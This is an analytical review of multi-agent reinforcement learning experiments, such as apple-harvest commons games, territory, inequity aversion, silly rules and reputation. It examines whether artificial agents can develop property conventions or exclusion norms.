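On the open map, however, agents are peaceful at first and fight more as they learn. This gives little support to the convention view, which predicts that fighting fades with training. Part of the reason may be that an agent in time-out misses very little when the orchard is nearly bare, so the risk of a time-out does little to deter agents from contesting an apple.

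It is also unclear how dependable the recovery is. The published plot of the three phases doesn't give the number of runs behind it, although a reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues had asked for that number. The paper gives the beam's length as ten squares in one place and twenty in another, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

Caftory and colleagues reproduced the collapse and recovery with Q-learners. They then tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a newer method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns only from recent play. Those agents stripped the orchard and never recovered under any settings or training length the researchers tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once every agent is greedy, recent play contains nothing better to learn from, whereas Q-learners also draw on a store of older experience.

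That can't be the whole explanation, because Q-learners sometimes fail as well. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten of them with a time-out beam and rewarded each only for the apples it collected itself. Averaged over ten runs, the return per agent peaked near 67 and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, and neither recovered. Wu's agents could see only five squares in each direction, while those in the original game could see twenty squares ahead, so they may have had more trouble finding others to hit. The safest conclusion is that selfish learners reliably deplete an open commons and only sometimes recover.

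### One armed agent among twelve

In the open orchard, agents can benefit from firing without holding any ground. Perolat and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent would ever close off part of the map for itself, and decided it would need an advantage. In a separate experiment, they let only one of the twelve agents fire. Over repeated runs, they counted the apples each agent collected and used the variance of its position to measure how widely it roamed.

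The armed agent roamed a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept a healthy stock inside its area, while the eleven unarmed agents stripped most of the rest of the orchard. In one typical round, it kept the others out of a region in the lower left corner.

This agent held a defended territory rather than just a home range, because it used its beam to drive others away from the small area it occupied. It learned to hold ground and to leave apples on the tree even though its reward counted only the apples it collected. Defending the territory probably led it to leave apples. With its rivals gone, the agent is in much the same position as the lone agent on the small map, so in the example of the apple that becomes three, it gets all three.

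This is strong evidence that exclusion can make a selfish learner conserve a resource, but much weaker evidence that ownership is a convention. The hawk-dove argument assumes equal contestants, but here eleven of the agents cannot fight, so they would lose to the armed agent whether they arrived first or last. Strength decides who controls the resource, as it does in the models with ranked agents once the gap between strong and weak is large enough.

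### Walls and doorways

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the map instead. They compared four layouts:

- In the basic layout, walls divide off four regions, each with a single entrance.
- The unequal layout also has single entrances, but in one region the apples stand closer together and so grow back faster.
- The porous layout adds two more entrances to each region.
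- The open layout has no inner walls.

Apart from the unequal layout, the maps have the same apples in the same places.

Outcomes were more unequal in the two layouts with single entrances, where an agent had only one doorway to watch. The first agent to learn to exclude the others could take the largest share of the apples for a long time.

To find out how long such an advantage lasts, the researchers picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 rounds and followed it through the rest of training. With several entrances or no inner walls, being first brought no advantage. The other agents eventually caught up with the early leader in the basic layout, but never did in the unequal layout.

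Inequality probably didn't last in the basic layout because an agent that came late could learn to hold another region just as good as the first. When one region is richer than the rest, a latecomer can catch up only by pushing out an agent that already knows how to guard the doorway. Lasting inequality among these agents therefore required both a doorway that one agent could guard and a region worth more than the others.

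These agents all have the same weapon, which makes the walled maps a better test of the convention view than the experiment with one armed agent. The results fit the idea that equally armed agents can come to hold territory. But the study measured how much each agent earned, which doesn't show who fired first, whether newcomers learned to turn back at the door, or whether the holder sometimes gave way instead. The doorway may also explain most of the result. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the second version of a set of test games for learning agents, includes a related map whose rooms have two entrances. According to its description, a player already inside can easily hit anyone coming through the entrance corridor. An agent with that advantage can win without any rule about who was there first.

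Later results with doorways are mixed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the first version of those test games, treats it as established that agents inside a walled region can learn to hit invaders in the corridor and then harvest sustainably. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, did not find this when they trained selfish PPO agents on a map with two rooms and one entrance to each. The agents scored 71 there and 67 on an open map. When every agent received the whole group's reward, they scored 338 on the two-room map and 420 on the open one. On average, the selfish agents left fewer than two apples on either map.

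In the training runs that Guo and colleagues plot, all the agents share one neural network, so whatever one agent learns, the others learn too, and none can be the first to learn to guard a door. This may explain why no agent gained territory through early luck, as happened in the 2017 study, even though the map had doorways. The cause could equally be a weakness in the learning method, since PPO agents also failed to recover on Caftory and colleagues' map.

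### Reading a Schelling diagram

Perolat and colleagues also examined the incentives each agent faced, using a diagram from economics. The diagram comes from Schelling's (1973) *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which studied either-or choices in which everyone's payoff depends on how many others choose each way. One example was hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, even though they thought it foolish.

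A Schelling diagram plots what a person gets from each of two choices against the number of others who have made one of them. If the curve for one choice is higher all the way across, that choice is dominant, meaning that it gives the person more whatever the others do. A third line shows the average over everybody, and its highest point shows which mixture of choices would be best for the group.

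In the commons game, agents choose between a policy that fires the beam and one that doesn't. Perolat and colleagues measured average returns in groups with different mixes of the two. Late in training, after 3,000 rounds, agents that fire earn more than agents that don't in every mix. Any agent that doesn't fire could therefore do better by switching, and the only stable outcome is for all twelve to fire. But the group does best when seven agents don't fire and five do. A reviewer of the paper thought the plot looked higher at six non-firing agents than at seven, but with either number the group would do better with less fighting than self-interest produces.

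However, the best outcome for the group still involves a good deal of fighting. After 500 rounds, replacing an agent that fires with one that doesn't lowers everyone else's returns. After 3,000 rounds, the effect depends on how many agents already don't fire. Once more than five don't, adding another helps the remaining shooters and hurts the other non-shooters. The shooters presumably gain because fewer beams threaten them, while the non-shooters lose because there is one more full-time picker and one fewer agent removing pickers.

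The orchard differs from the many-person Prisoner's Dilemma as Schelling defined it, in which everyone benefits whenever another person gives up the dominant choice. In the orchard, disarming a few agents would help the group, but disarming all of them would leave nothing to limit the picking. Schelling also described cases in which the group does best if some people don't take part, such as a badly designed scheme to ration driving that works best with about three quarters of drivers in it.

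The diagram also depends on which two choices the researchers compare. For their own diagrams, Guo and colleagues compared agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained only on their individual rewards. On the open map, when the other agents were restrained, an agent did better by being restrained than by being greedy, so it had no incentive to switch. But a single greedy agent hurt everyone badly, because it took the last apple in each patch. On the map with two rooms, it took more than one greedy agent to do that much harm, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find the door to the other.

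Neither version can reveal a rule of ownership. The 2017 diagram would group an agent that follows the bourgeois strategy with agents that shoot at everyone, because both fire. To see whether following a convention increases an agent's reward, researchers would need to sort policies by whether they fire at home, away from home, or both.

### Two ways for the orchard to survive

Perolat and colleagues draw three main conclusions for social scientists. First, the agents overcame the collapse by reducing the number of agents in play to what the orchard could support, which nobody had written into the model. Second, agents can learn by trial and error to exclude others, and they are more likely to harvest sustainably in areas they have "privatized" than elsewhere. Third, inequality appears when exclusion is easy, especially where the landscape provides natural boundaries.

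Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also formed territories, both in real fisheries and in a laboratory game much like this one, where players divided the resource among themselves. They suggest that trial and error without negotiation may sometimes be enough for a group to use a shared resource well, and note that other organisms manage it too.

In the first two conclusions, agents use beams and the apples survive, but for different reasons. In the open orchard, all the agents fight and no one needs to own anything. An apple that one agent leaves will probably go to another, and the apples survive because fighting reduces the number of pickers. In the experiment with one armed agent, that agent can come back for the apples it leaves, so it has a reason to pick more slowly. Only this second result matches the economic argument for private property.

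Later papers describe the open-map result in conflicting ways. Caftory and colleagues write that the agents eventually adopt more sustainable ways of harvesting, which suggests restraint. Wu writes that the agents exclude competitors and do not voluntarily restrain themselves. The first *Melting Pot* paper cites the 2017 study, among others, for the finding that selfish agents ruin an open orchard, but omits the recovery. Wu's description is closest to the original paper's explanation, provided that "exclude" means temporarily removing agents from the game, not keeping them out of a territory.

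An experiment could separate the two mechanisms by disabling the beam and having the game remove agents at random, as often as the trained agents had removed each other. If the open orchard survives because removals leave fewer agents picking apples, it should still survive. But an agent that had been conserving its own corner should lose its reason to do so, because random removals wouldn't keep its neighbours away from the apples it had left to grow.

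## The view that property rests on built-in social motives

A rival view holds that built-in social motives explain why a rule about possession should favour the holder over the newcomer, and why bystanders object when one stranger robs another. Self-interest alone doesn't explain either. Psychologists and economists look for such motives in people, where they may have evolved. AI researchers add social preferences to the rewards of learning agents and measure whether a shared orchard lasts longer.

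### A sense of ownership in people

Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two mental systems working together. One handles competition for possession and is also found in many other species. The other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing, joint work and trade. Boyer rejects as ad hoc the idea that people simply absorb ownership from their culture's norms, and objects that a built-in theory of ownership would assume the ideas that need explaining. Boyer also claims that the two systems explain marginal cases, such as whether people own their seat on a bus or their place in a queue.

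The competitive system produces roughly the behaviour that the hawk-dove game describes, and a selfish learner might acquire something like it by trial and error. Boyer's main addition to that game is the cooperative system. On Boyer's account, people leave a neighbour's goods alone because the neighbour is a potential partner, so respect should weaken towards people who are not potential partners. *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (Boyer, 2023), a reply to commentators, treats social norms of property as a consequence of this psychology. The convention view holds instead that the shared practice comes first and the feelings about it develop later.

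Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, propose that evolution may have led people to feel they own what they possess first or make themselves because the feeling gives them an advantage over anyone who tries to take it. The hawk-dove example, in which the resource is worth 4 and losing a fight reduces the payoff by 6, shows how that could work. Suppose holders become so attached to the resource that they value keeping it at 7. A holder then expects (7 − 6)/2, or 0.5, from fighting a newcomer that fights back. This is better than the 0 it gets by yielding, so it fights whatever the newcomer does. The newcomer still values the resource at 4 and expects −1 from a fight, so it gives way.

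With this much attachment, the opposite rule, under which holders yield, can't survive. The attachment also does holders very little harm, because newcomers who expect a fight stay away. So a built-in motive can decide between the two rules, which the simple hawk-dove game doesn't do, even where the resource doesn't grow back and so there is no future harvest to protect.

### Evidence from children and adults

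Much of the evidence for an early sense of ownership comes from preschoolers. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, investigated whether preschoolers use a "first possession" rule, under which the first person to have an object owns it even if others have it later. If children see a boy and then a girl play with a ball, they tend to say that the ball is the boy's. Later experiments by Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues, in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, suggest that children infer ownership by reasoning about the object's history rather than directly from who had it first. First possession is presumably a clue to that history.

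In the ball story, a child might assume that the boy owned the ball before he played with it. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, avoided this problem with stories about someone discovering an unowned object. When first possession was the only cue, both the younger and the older children in their sample of three- to six-year-olds relied on it. But the rule has limits. Blake and Harris (2009) describe experiments in which three- and four-year-olds were unsure whether a toy given as a present belonged to the giver or the recipient, unless it came in a wrapped box.

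*Exploring the first possessor bias in children* points out that two-year-olds already use possessive words and like a thing more once it is theirs, and suggests that ownership is a basic part of how the human mind works. *Primacy of property or the subordination of property rights* argues instead that although all children may want to call things "mine", they have to learn from others what "not yours" means, and each generation teaches this to the next. The preschool studies can't show which view is right, because three-year-olds in China and the West have already spent much of their lives hearing adults tell them whose toy is whose.

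Children's behavior also fits poorly with Boyer's model. By about three, they will defend another person's property against a third party, but they keep grabbing things from their peers for years. If enforcement on behalf of others grew out of respect between two partners, restraint should come first. Defending other people's property and respecting it oneself seem to develop separately, and an artificial agent might do either without the other.

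DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, ran an experiment with people much like the commons game. Participants steered avatars around a virtual world, where they could forage and fight for food worth real money. When the food lay in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage.

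DeScioli and Wilson compare this to the way animals adjust their fighting to the food supply, but they call it an "ownership convention", and the result fits either view. If people instinctively deferred to first arrivals everywhere, they would have done so in both worlds. An instinct that responds to damaging conflict would produce the observed pattern, but so would people working out a convention where they need one, or applying one they already knew from everyday life.

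### Envy and guilt as rewards

Research on artificial agents starts from a practical failure: selfish learners often strip a commons bare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to fix this by making agents dislike unequal rewards. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had devised the formula in 1999 to model people's concern for fairness. An agent's total reward U is:

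U = r − α/(N − 1) × (total by which others are ahead) − β/(N − 1) × (total by which others are behind)

- r is what the agent itself earns, and N is the number of agents.
- α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. To get the total, one adds up the gaps to every agent that has earned more.
- β sets how much it dislikes being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Here one adds up the gaps to every agent that has earned less.

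Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose agent A has earned 4, agent B has earned 12, and three others have earned 2 each. A is 8 behind B, which subtracts 5/4 × 8 = 10 from A's total. A is also 2 ahead of each of the other three, or 6 in all, which subtracts another 0.05/4 × 6 = 0.075. A's total is therefore 4 − 10 − 0.075, or about −6.1, although it has more apples than most of the others.

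The agents played Harvest, a five-player game in which, as in the commons game, apples grow back only near other apples. Its beam imposes a fine instead of a time-out. The agent that fires loses 1 and the agent it hits loses 50. If A fines B, A's reward drops to 3 and B's to −38. Because nobody is far ahead of A any more, A's total rises to about 2.5. A selfish agent in A's place would have lost 1. Envy therefore gives an agent a reason to give up some of its own reward to reduce that of an agent with more.

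The agents collect apples at different times, so they compare running totals of reward in which older rewards count less. The penalties apply at every step while a gap lasts, so even a small weight adds up. Every agent can also see all the others' totals, though few fishermen have this information about their rivals.

### How each dislike affects over-harvesting

Hughes and colleagues tested the two dislikes separately. In Harvest, giving all five agents guilt only slightly improved apples eaten, total reward and sustainability compared with selfish agents. Envy improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents had it.

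Envy discourages over-harvesting by prompting fines. When one agent strips a patch and earns more than the others, an envious agent's reward falls immediately, and it fines the culprit. The culprit then learns to associate over-harvesting with an immediate loss, whereas the natural penalty, a bare patch, comes much later and affects everyone. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the agents no longer policed over-harvesting effectively.

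In Harvest, guilt is a poor guide for the greedy agent, which it should make hold back by itself. Whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, and an agent in a thick patch can get ahead harmlessly. If all five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, nobody is ahead, so nobody feels guilty. Guilt did far better in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, because cleaning makes more apples for the others and so directly reduces the cleaner's lead. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. Envy brought no such benefit in Cleanup.

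The envious solution is also very wasteful. The agents preserved the apples but lost a lot of reward to fines, each of which cancels out the reward from 50 apples. Hughes and colleagues compare this to laboratory games in which people also punish each other at great expense.

### Mixed social preferences

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a preferred division of rewards, expressed as an angle. The angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 45 degrees if everyone earns the same, and about 27 degrees if the agent earns 2 and the others average 1. Each agent has a target angle and loses more reward the further the actual angle is from it. An altruistic agent has a target of 90 degrees, which means the others get everything.

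Earlier work had usually given every agent the same preference. McKee and colleagues compared such uniform populations with mixed ones. Each population had 30 agents, which met in random groups of five. They played a version of Harvest with separate patches, where each patch dies permanently when an agent eats its last apple.

| Population | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 |
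| All even-handed (45°) | 666 | 0.97 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

A preference for equal shares barely helped, while altruism helped a great deal but left a few agents with most of the apples. Every agent wanted the others to have the reward, but some had to eat the apples, and a minority specialized in doing so. Mixed populations spread the harvest more widely, with a median return of 27.8 against 15.8 for uniform ones.

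McKee and colleagues then examined one successful mixed population. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further from other agents. McKee and colleagues describe this spacing as a convention that protects the patches, since several agents in one patch can quickly deplete it.

This is the closest any of these populations came to dividing up the ground, apparently without force. But keeping one's distance is weaker than respecting a claim, because an altruist that avoids a crowded patch would presumably do so whichever agent had arrived first, and might give up its own patch just as readily. Nobody tested whether agents returned to the same patch, or whether they treated a patch differently when its usual occupant was away.

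### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both motives into one reward. With two agents in Harvest, an agent's total was:

U = (0.3 × own^0.6 + 0.7 × other's^0.6)^(1/0.6)

The formula expresses altruism by giving the agent's own harvest a weight of 0.3 and the other's a weight of 0.7. The exponent expresses fairness. An exponent of 1 would add the weighted harvests, while lower values penalize uneven ones. The agents applied the formula to expected future rewards rather than past ones.

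If two agents divide 20 apples, an agent with these settings scores 2.7 when it gets them all, 10 when they share equally, and 11 when the other gets everything. It scores highest when the other agent gets about 18 apples and it keeps 2. Altruism clearly dominates at these settings, and any equality between the agents has to come from both being equally generous.

The generous pair earned 0.72 per step. A pair trained on the group's average reward earned 0.58, a selfish pair 0.49, and a pair with the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues 0.43. The generous agents harvested at a steady rate, while the selfish and inequity-averse agents had hardly any apples left by the end of the round. Yet the selfish pair had the highest equality score, 0.99. Its agents depleted the orchard in almost equal shares, which helps to explain why a preference for fairness does so little in this game. When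 Wei and colleagues varied the fairness exponent in groups of five, they saw no significant difference until they made it extreme, and even then it only partly prevented the decline.

Wei and colleagues trained all the Harvest pairs from a single random seed, so luck may account for some of these differences. Inequity aversion's poor performance also conflicts with the result of Hughes and colleagues, who used five agents and a different learning setup.

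Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders, which they list as a limitation because punishment helps to sustain cooperation among people. This tendency also means that the orchard survived without exclusion. The agents could have used their beam to try to drive each other away, but an agent whose main motive is for its neighbour to eat has little reason to do so.

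### The convention theorist's reply

A convention theorist can accept all of these results and still deny that property needs social motives, because adding a motive may improve an outcome without being necessary for it. Selfish learners in the commons game sometimes recovered from collapse, and the only armed agent guarded a corner and conserved its apples without any concern for others.

The comparison with selfish agents is also less fair than it looks, because the later experiments replaced the time-out with a fine, which leaves the rival in the orchard to keep picking. A selfish agent could benefit from fining a rival only if the rival learned to stay away, and in McKee and colleagues' populations much of that benefit would have gone to other agents, because the group changed after every round. Their selfish agents soon stopped firing. This shows that selfish agents don't use a weapon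 that brings them nothing, but it doesn't show what they would have done with the time-out beam. McKee and colleagues' formula also penalizes a "selfish" agent whenever others earn anything, so the experiment isn't quite a test of plain self-interest.

The argument about necessity is limited, however, because the selfish learners achieved territory at most. No selfish learner in these experiments has shown that it respects a claim it could safely ignore, or that it reacts when one neighbour robs another. Self-interest may therefore be enough to produce defended territory but not property.

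The convention theorist can also say that restraint out of fairness is different from respect for a holder. Inequity aversion depends on how much each agent has earned, not on who was there first. If both agents in the hawk-dove example have an envy weight of 5, a newcomer that yields gets nothing and is 4 behind, for a total of −20. If it fights, half the time it wins 4, and half the time it loses 6 and is 10 behind, for a total of −56. Fighting therefore averages −26, so the newcomer still yields. But the same calculation applies to a holder under the opposite rule, where holders yield to newcomers, so envy supports both rules equally and can't explain why one of them wins.

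A side experiment by Hughes and colleagues illustrates the difference. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed whatever its neighbour had not yet collected, but it gained no apples by doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it. In another version, one agent had all the apples and could send the rest of them to its neighbour. Guilty agents did so significantly more often than selfish ones. Of the three kinds of agent, the selfish ones came closest to leaving each other's apples alone.

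This part of the reply succeeds against the social preferences that AI researchers have tried so far. Envy, guilt and altruism can all lead agents to leave apples on the trees, but none of these motives distinguishes the holder of a resource from anyone else, and the most successful ones reduced the need to keep others out.

The reply is weaker against a human sense of ownership, which does refer to the holder. An attachment to one's own things, or a readiness to see the first possessor as the owner, is the kind of tie-breaker that the simple convention model lacks. A convention theorist can answer that people, including the participants in DeScioli and Wilson's game, acquire these attitudes by growing up among conventions. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' judgments about disputed ownership broadly resemble people's, so the models seem to have picked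 up these attitudes too.

The two views may be compatible for people. Eswaran and Neary argue that natural selection favours a sense of ownership because it benefits whoever has it, so competition for scarce resources produced the individual's social motive. If they are right, artificial agents might also become attached to their holdings, provided that a designer let selection shape their rewards over many generations and judged the agents only by how many apples they collected. Hughes and colleagues, McKee and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues instead chose the form of the motive themselves.

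## The view that exclusion norms need shared punishment

Supporters of a third view hold that a norm exists only where a group classifies acts as approved or disapproved and its members punish disapproved acts even when they aren't the victims. Neither self-interest nor the social preferences that researchers have built into agents can explain why a bystander would step in when one neighbour robs another.

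Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) use a definition of this kind in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. A classification scheme labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme penalizes agents that take the punishable ones. Köster and colleagues argue that, historically, ordinary group members have done most of the enforcement voluntarily, with penalties that range from mild criticism to expulsion and violence. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker announced the rules but left private individuals to enforce them. Agents in such a system can comply without grasping the idea of a rule, as long as they avoid the acts that the group punishes.

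On this definition, an agent that follows the bourgeois strategy and fires at everyone who enters its corner has not established a norm, however well it keeps the corner. Bystanders would have to fire at the intruder too. Why they would do so is harder to explain, because a bystander gives up picking time and the holder gets most of the benefit. Researchers who train learning agents to enforce norms have usually solved this problem by rewarding the bystander in some way.

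### A poisonous berry and a harmless one

Köster and colleagues trained populations of twelve reinforcement learners, eight of which played in each 1,000-step round. The agents ate berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. Because the agent had probably eaten many other berries in the meantime, it could hardly tell which one had caused the drop. Berries grew back quickly, so agents had little reason to compete for them.

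Each agent could fire a beam at the others. If it hit, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, the game's rules also made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the others but not to itself, and whoever hit it received 35 points. Its colour then returned to normal.

| Target of the beam | Shooter | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
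| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A correct hit therefore earned almost as much as four berries. An agent gained 4 points from eating a forbidden berry and lost 35 if another agent hit it for doing so. Leaving the poison aside, eating the berry raised an agent's expected score unless others punished more than about 11 percent of offences (4/35). So the group had to become fairly good at punishing before any member had a reason to obey.

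The agents learned in that order. They first stopped hitting unmarked players. Hits on marked players then rose as agents got better at catching them, and later fell along with the number of forbidden berries eaten. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

In a third set of populations, the game also marked agents that ate one particular harmless berry. This extra taboo is a "silly rule". It protects nobody, and each punishment for breaking it costs the group 20 points. Even so, these populations were better at avoiding poison throughout training. The likely explanation runs as follows:

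1. Beginners eat whatever they find. If all colours are equally common, one berry in 24 breaks the single taboo, but one in 12 breaks one of the two.
2. Marked agents are therefore about twice as common, and a beginner that fires at random is more likely to hit one and earn 15 points.
3. The mark looks the same for both offences, so agents that practise on one offence also get better at punishing the other.
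4. As punishment becomes more reliable, a loss of 35 points soon follows a forbidden berry. An agent can connect that loss with the berry far more easily than it can connect the poison.
5. The agent learns to avoid both forbidden colours, one of which happens to be poisonous.

Early in training, populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries than populations with one. Later they ate fewer, even though twice as many kinds of berry were forbidden. Some populations with one taboo also went back to hitting unmarked players, but no population with two taboos did.

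The gain in total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 30 populations. Those with the silly rule earned significantly more in the third and fourth periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), but not at the end. The advantage tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, though it didn't grow steadily with either. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the journal version, makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that the extra taboo improves overall returns.

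These experiments show that agents with no concern for one another can learn to punish offenders even when they aren't the victims. But the designers chose the forbidden berries, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show norms emerging. The reward matters most here because it works like a bounty. Without it, an agent that hits an offender loses 20 points, and nothing in the results suggests that any agent would accept that loss out of disapproval.

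### Agreement without a duty to punish

A convention theorist might reply that groups can settle on common rules without shared punishment. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. They started from Hume's example of two rowers and asked whether trial and error was enough to produce a convention among 24 learners that disagreed about which outcome was best.

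The agents lived in a field with berries of five colours. Each agent got 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and could replant unripe berries in a colour of its choice. Berries ripened much faster when many other berries had the same colour. Everyone therefore gained if one colour took over, but agents with different favourites preferred different colours, and planting took time away from eating.

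In one long run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group began by planting berries of its favourite colour. Over time, members of two of the smaller groups switched to red, the largest group's favourite. They received no reward for conforming, but because red was spreading, an agent that planted it got more berries than one that kept planting its own favourite.

The agents did not make the whole field one colour, however. Even when all 24 had the same favourite, they lost their incentive to plant once about 58 percent of the berries shared a colour, because each then did better by eating while others planted. Yet when a round began with the whole field already yellow, agents with four different favourites neither replanted nor fired at one another.

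So learners can adopt and keep a convention that goes against their own tastes, with no built-in motive to punish. This supports the convention view, but the parallel with property is loose because every agent may eat the berries of the winning colour, while a newcomer that respects someone else's patch gets nothing from that patch. The agents also stop cooperating when an individual loses more than it gains by cooperating, which is where supporters of shared punishment expect norms to be needed.

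### Learning what the group disapproves of

In the silly-rules game, the designers decided which acts were wrong. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents instead learned which acts to treat as wrong from one another's behaviour.

Their agents receive a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record notes what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a small neural network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it. The classifier then determines an extra reward:

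- If the agent fires and the estimate is at least 50 percent, it gains α.
- If it fires and the estimate is lower, it loses β.
- If it doesn't fire, it gains and loses nothing.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent did well by punishing whatever the group punished and badly by punishing anything else.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games. One was a version of the berry field with red, green and blue berries, in which half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. The other had two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of them. Agents took on the colour of their latest planting or cleaning and tended to turn grey when they ate, so others could see who was eating without doing the work.

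Suppose that early in training, agents happen to hit grey neighbours with the beam slightly more often than red ones. The classifiers learn this difference, and agents then earn extra reward for hitting grey neighbours. They do it more often, which makes the pattern clearer and the classifiers more accurate. Grey agents learn that they can avoid being hit by planting red. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

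It worked in both games. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the berries on average, and agents earned more reward than ordinary learners even after subtracting the reward they lost from being hit. Over ten runs of the cleaning game, they settled on one kind of pollution and again earned more. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in when agents fired and at whom.

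Some populations settled on blue, the colour that no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish idlers, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and any agent that plants another colour risks being punished with the beam. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might always arrive at harmful or very unfair norms. They regard this as realistic, since human societies have many such norms.

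The method also depends on help from the designers, who stop the classifiers' learning after 50 million steps. Without this freeze, returns rose sharply and then declined, perhaps because a classifier stops recognizing an act as wrong once nobody commits it. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves still beat ordinary learners, but did worse than agents with the public record.

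With this agent, private defence could become an exclusion norm. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers may first learn a pattern as simple as firing at anyone who might compete for a nearby berry. If holders in an orchard fired mainly at newcomers, for selfish reasons, the classifiers could learn that pattern too, and bystanders would then earn extra reward for also firing at newcomers.

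The obstacle is that the classifier takes a single image as input. The agent's colour shows whether it is idle, but an image of two agents beside an apple tree doesn't show which of them was there first. A designer could colour each square to show which agent last harvested it. Otherwise the classifier would need a memory, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest extending it to short video clips.

### Whether the motive to punish is a human value

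Vinitsky and colleagues modelled the extra reward on people, who they assume have an inner motive to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. If this motive is a distinctively human value, any exclusion norm among such agents would partly reflect a human value built into them from the start.

According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much human enforcement of norms depends on general processes that people share with other animals. People and animals like what is familiar, and unexpected events tend to upset them. Someone who sees an unusual act feels worse and so becomes less friendly towards the person who did it. If that is right, a designer could replace an agent's reward for conforming with a simple dislike of surprise, which is less specific to humans and doesn't involve groups or approval.

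People also seem to learn how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies, which suggests that newcomers can learn them. This variation makes it less likely that people are born with a detailed programme for punishment, but it doesn't explain why they want to follow the local practice.

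The reward for conforming favours no owner, colour or idea of fairness, so a rule about trespass that grew out of it would not be one the designers had written in. But the reward also gives agents a reason to take sides in someone else's quarrel, which selfish agents lack and which Hume attributed to sympathy. If a population needed this reward in order to punish trespass, that would show that property can arise without a human idea of property, which is a weaker result than property arising from self-interest alone.

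The bounty in the silly-rules game raises a different difficulty, because someone had to decide which acts would earn the punisher a reward. Human values therefore enter through the payment scheme, even though the agents care only about their own points and have no human values among their motives.

### Gossip in the orchard

Wu's experiments bring public disapproval into Harvest, the orchard game in which ten selfish learners had depleted the apples and never recovered. Wu gave agents opinions of one another, which they formed by fixed rules:

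- An agent loses standing with an observer if it eats one of the last two apples in the observer's view, and gains standing if it stands next to such an apple and leaves it.
- If an observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view loses standing.
- An agent loses standing if it fires the time-out beam at anyone in good standing.

Agents then averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents or of all agents, depending on how far gossip could spread. An agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, became part of its reward at every step.

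All the versions with reputation ended with returns above 110 apples per agent, compared with about 50 for selfish agents, and the apples lasted longer. The further gossip spread, the more consistently agents aimed the beam at those with bad reputations. Gossip that reached everyone produced the most apples, but they were shared least equally, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target everywhere and had little chance to restore it. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the gain without the extra inequality.

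The agents get a very large reward for a good reputation. A perfect reputation is worth 1 point at every step, the same as an apple, while a selfish agent averaged only about 50 apples in a whole round. Wu chose both this weight and the conduct that earns approval. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to harvest sparingly when they get a large reward for being seen to do so, but it doesn't show where the standard of good conduct comes from. Wu also assumes that agents never lie about one another.

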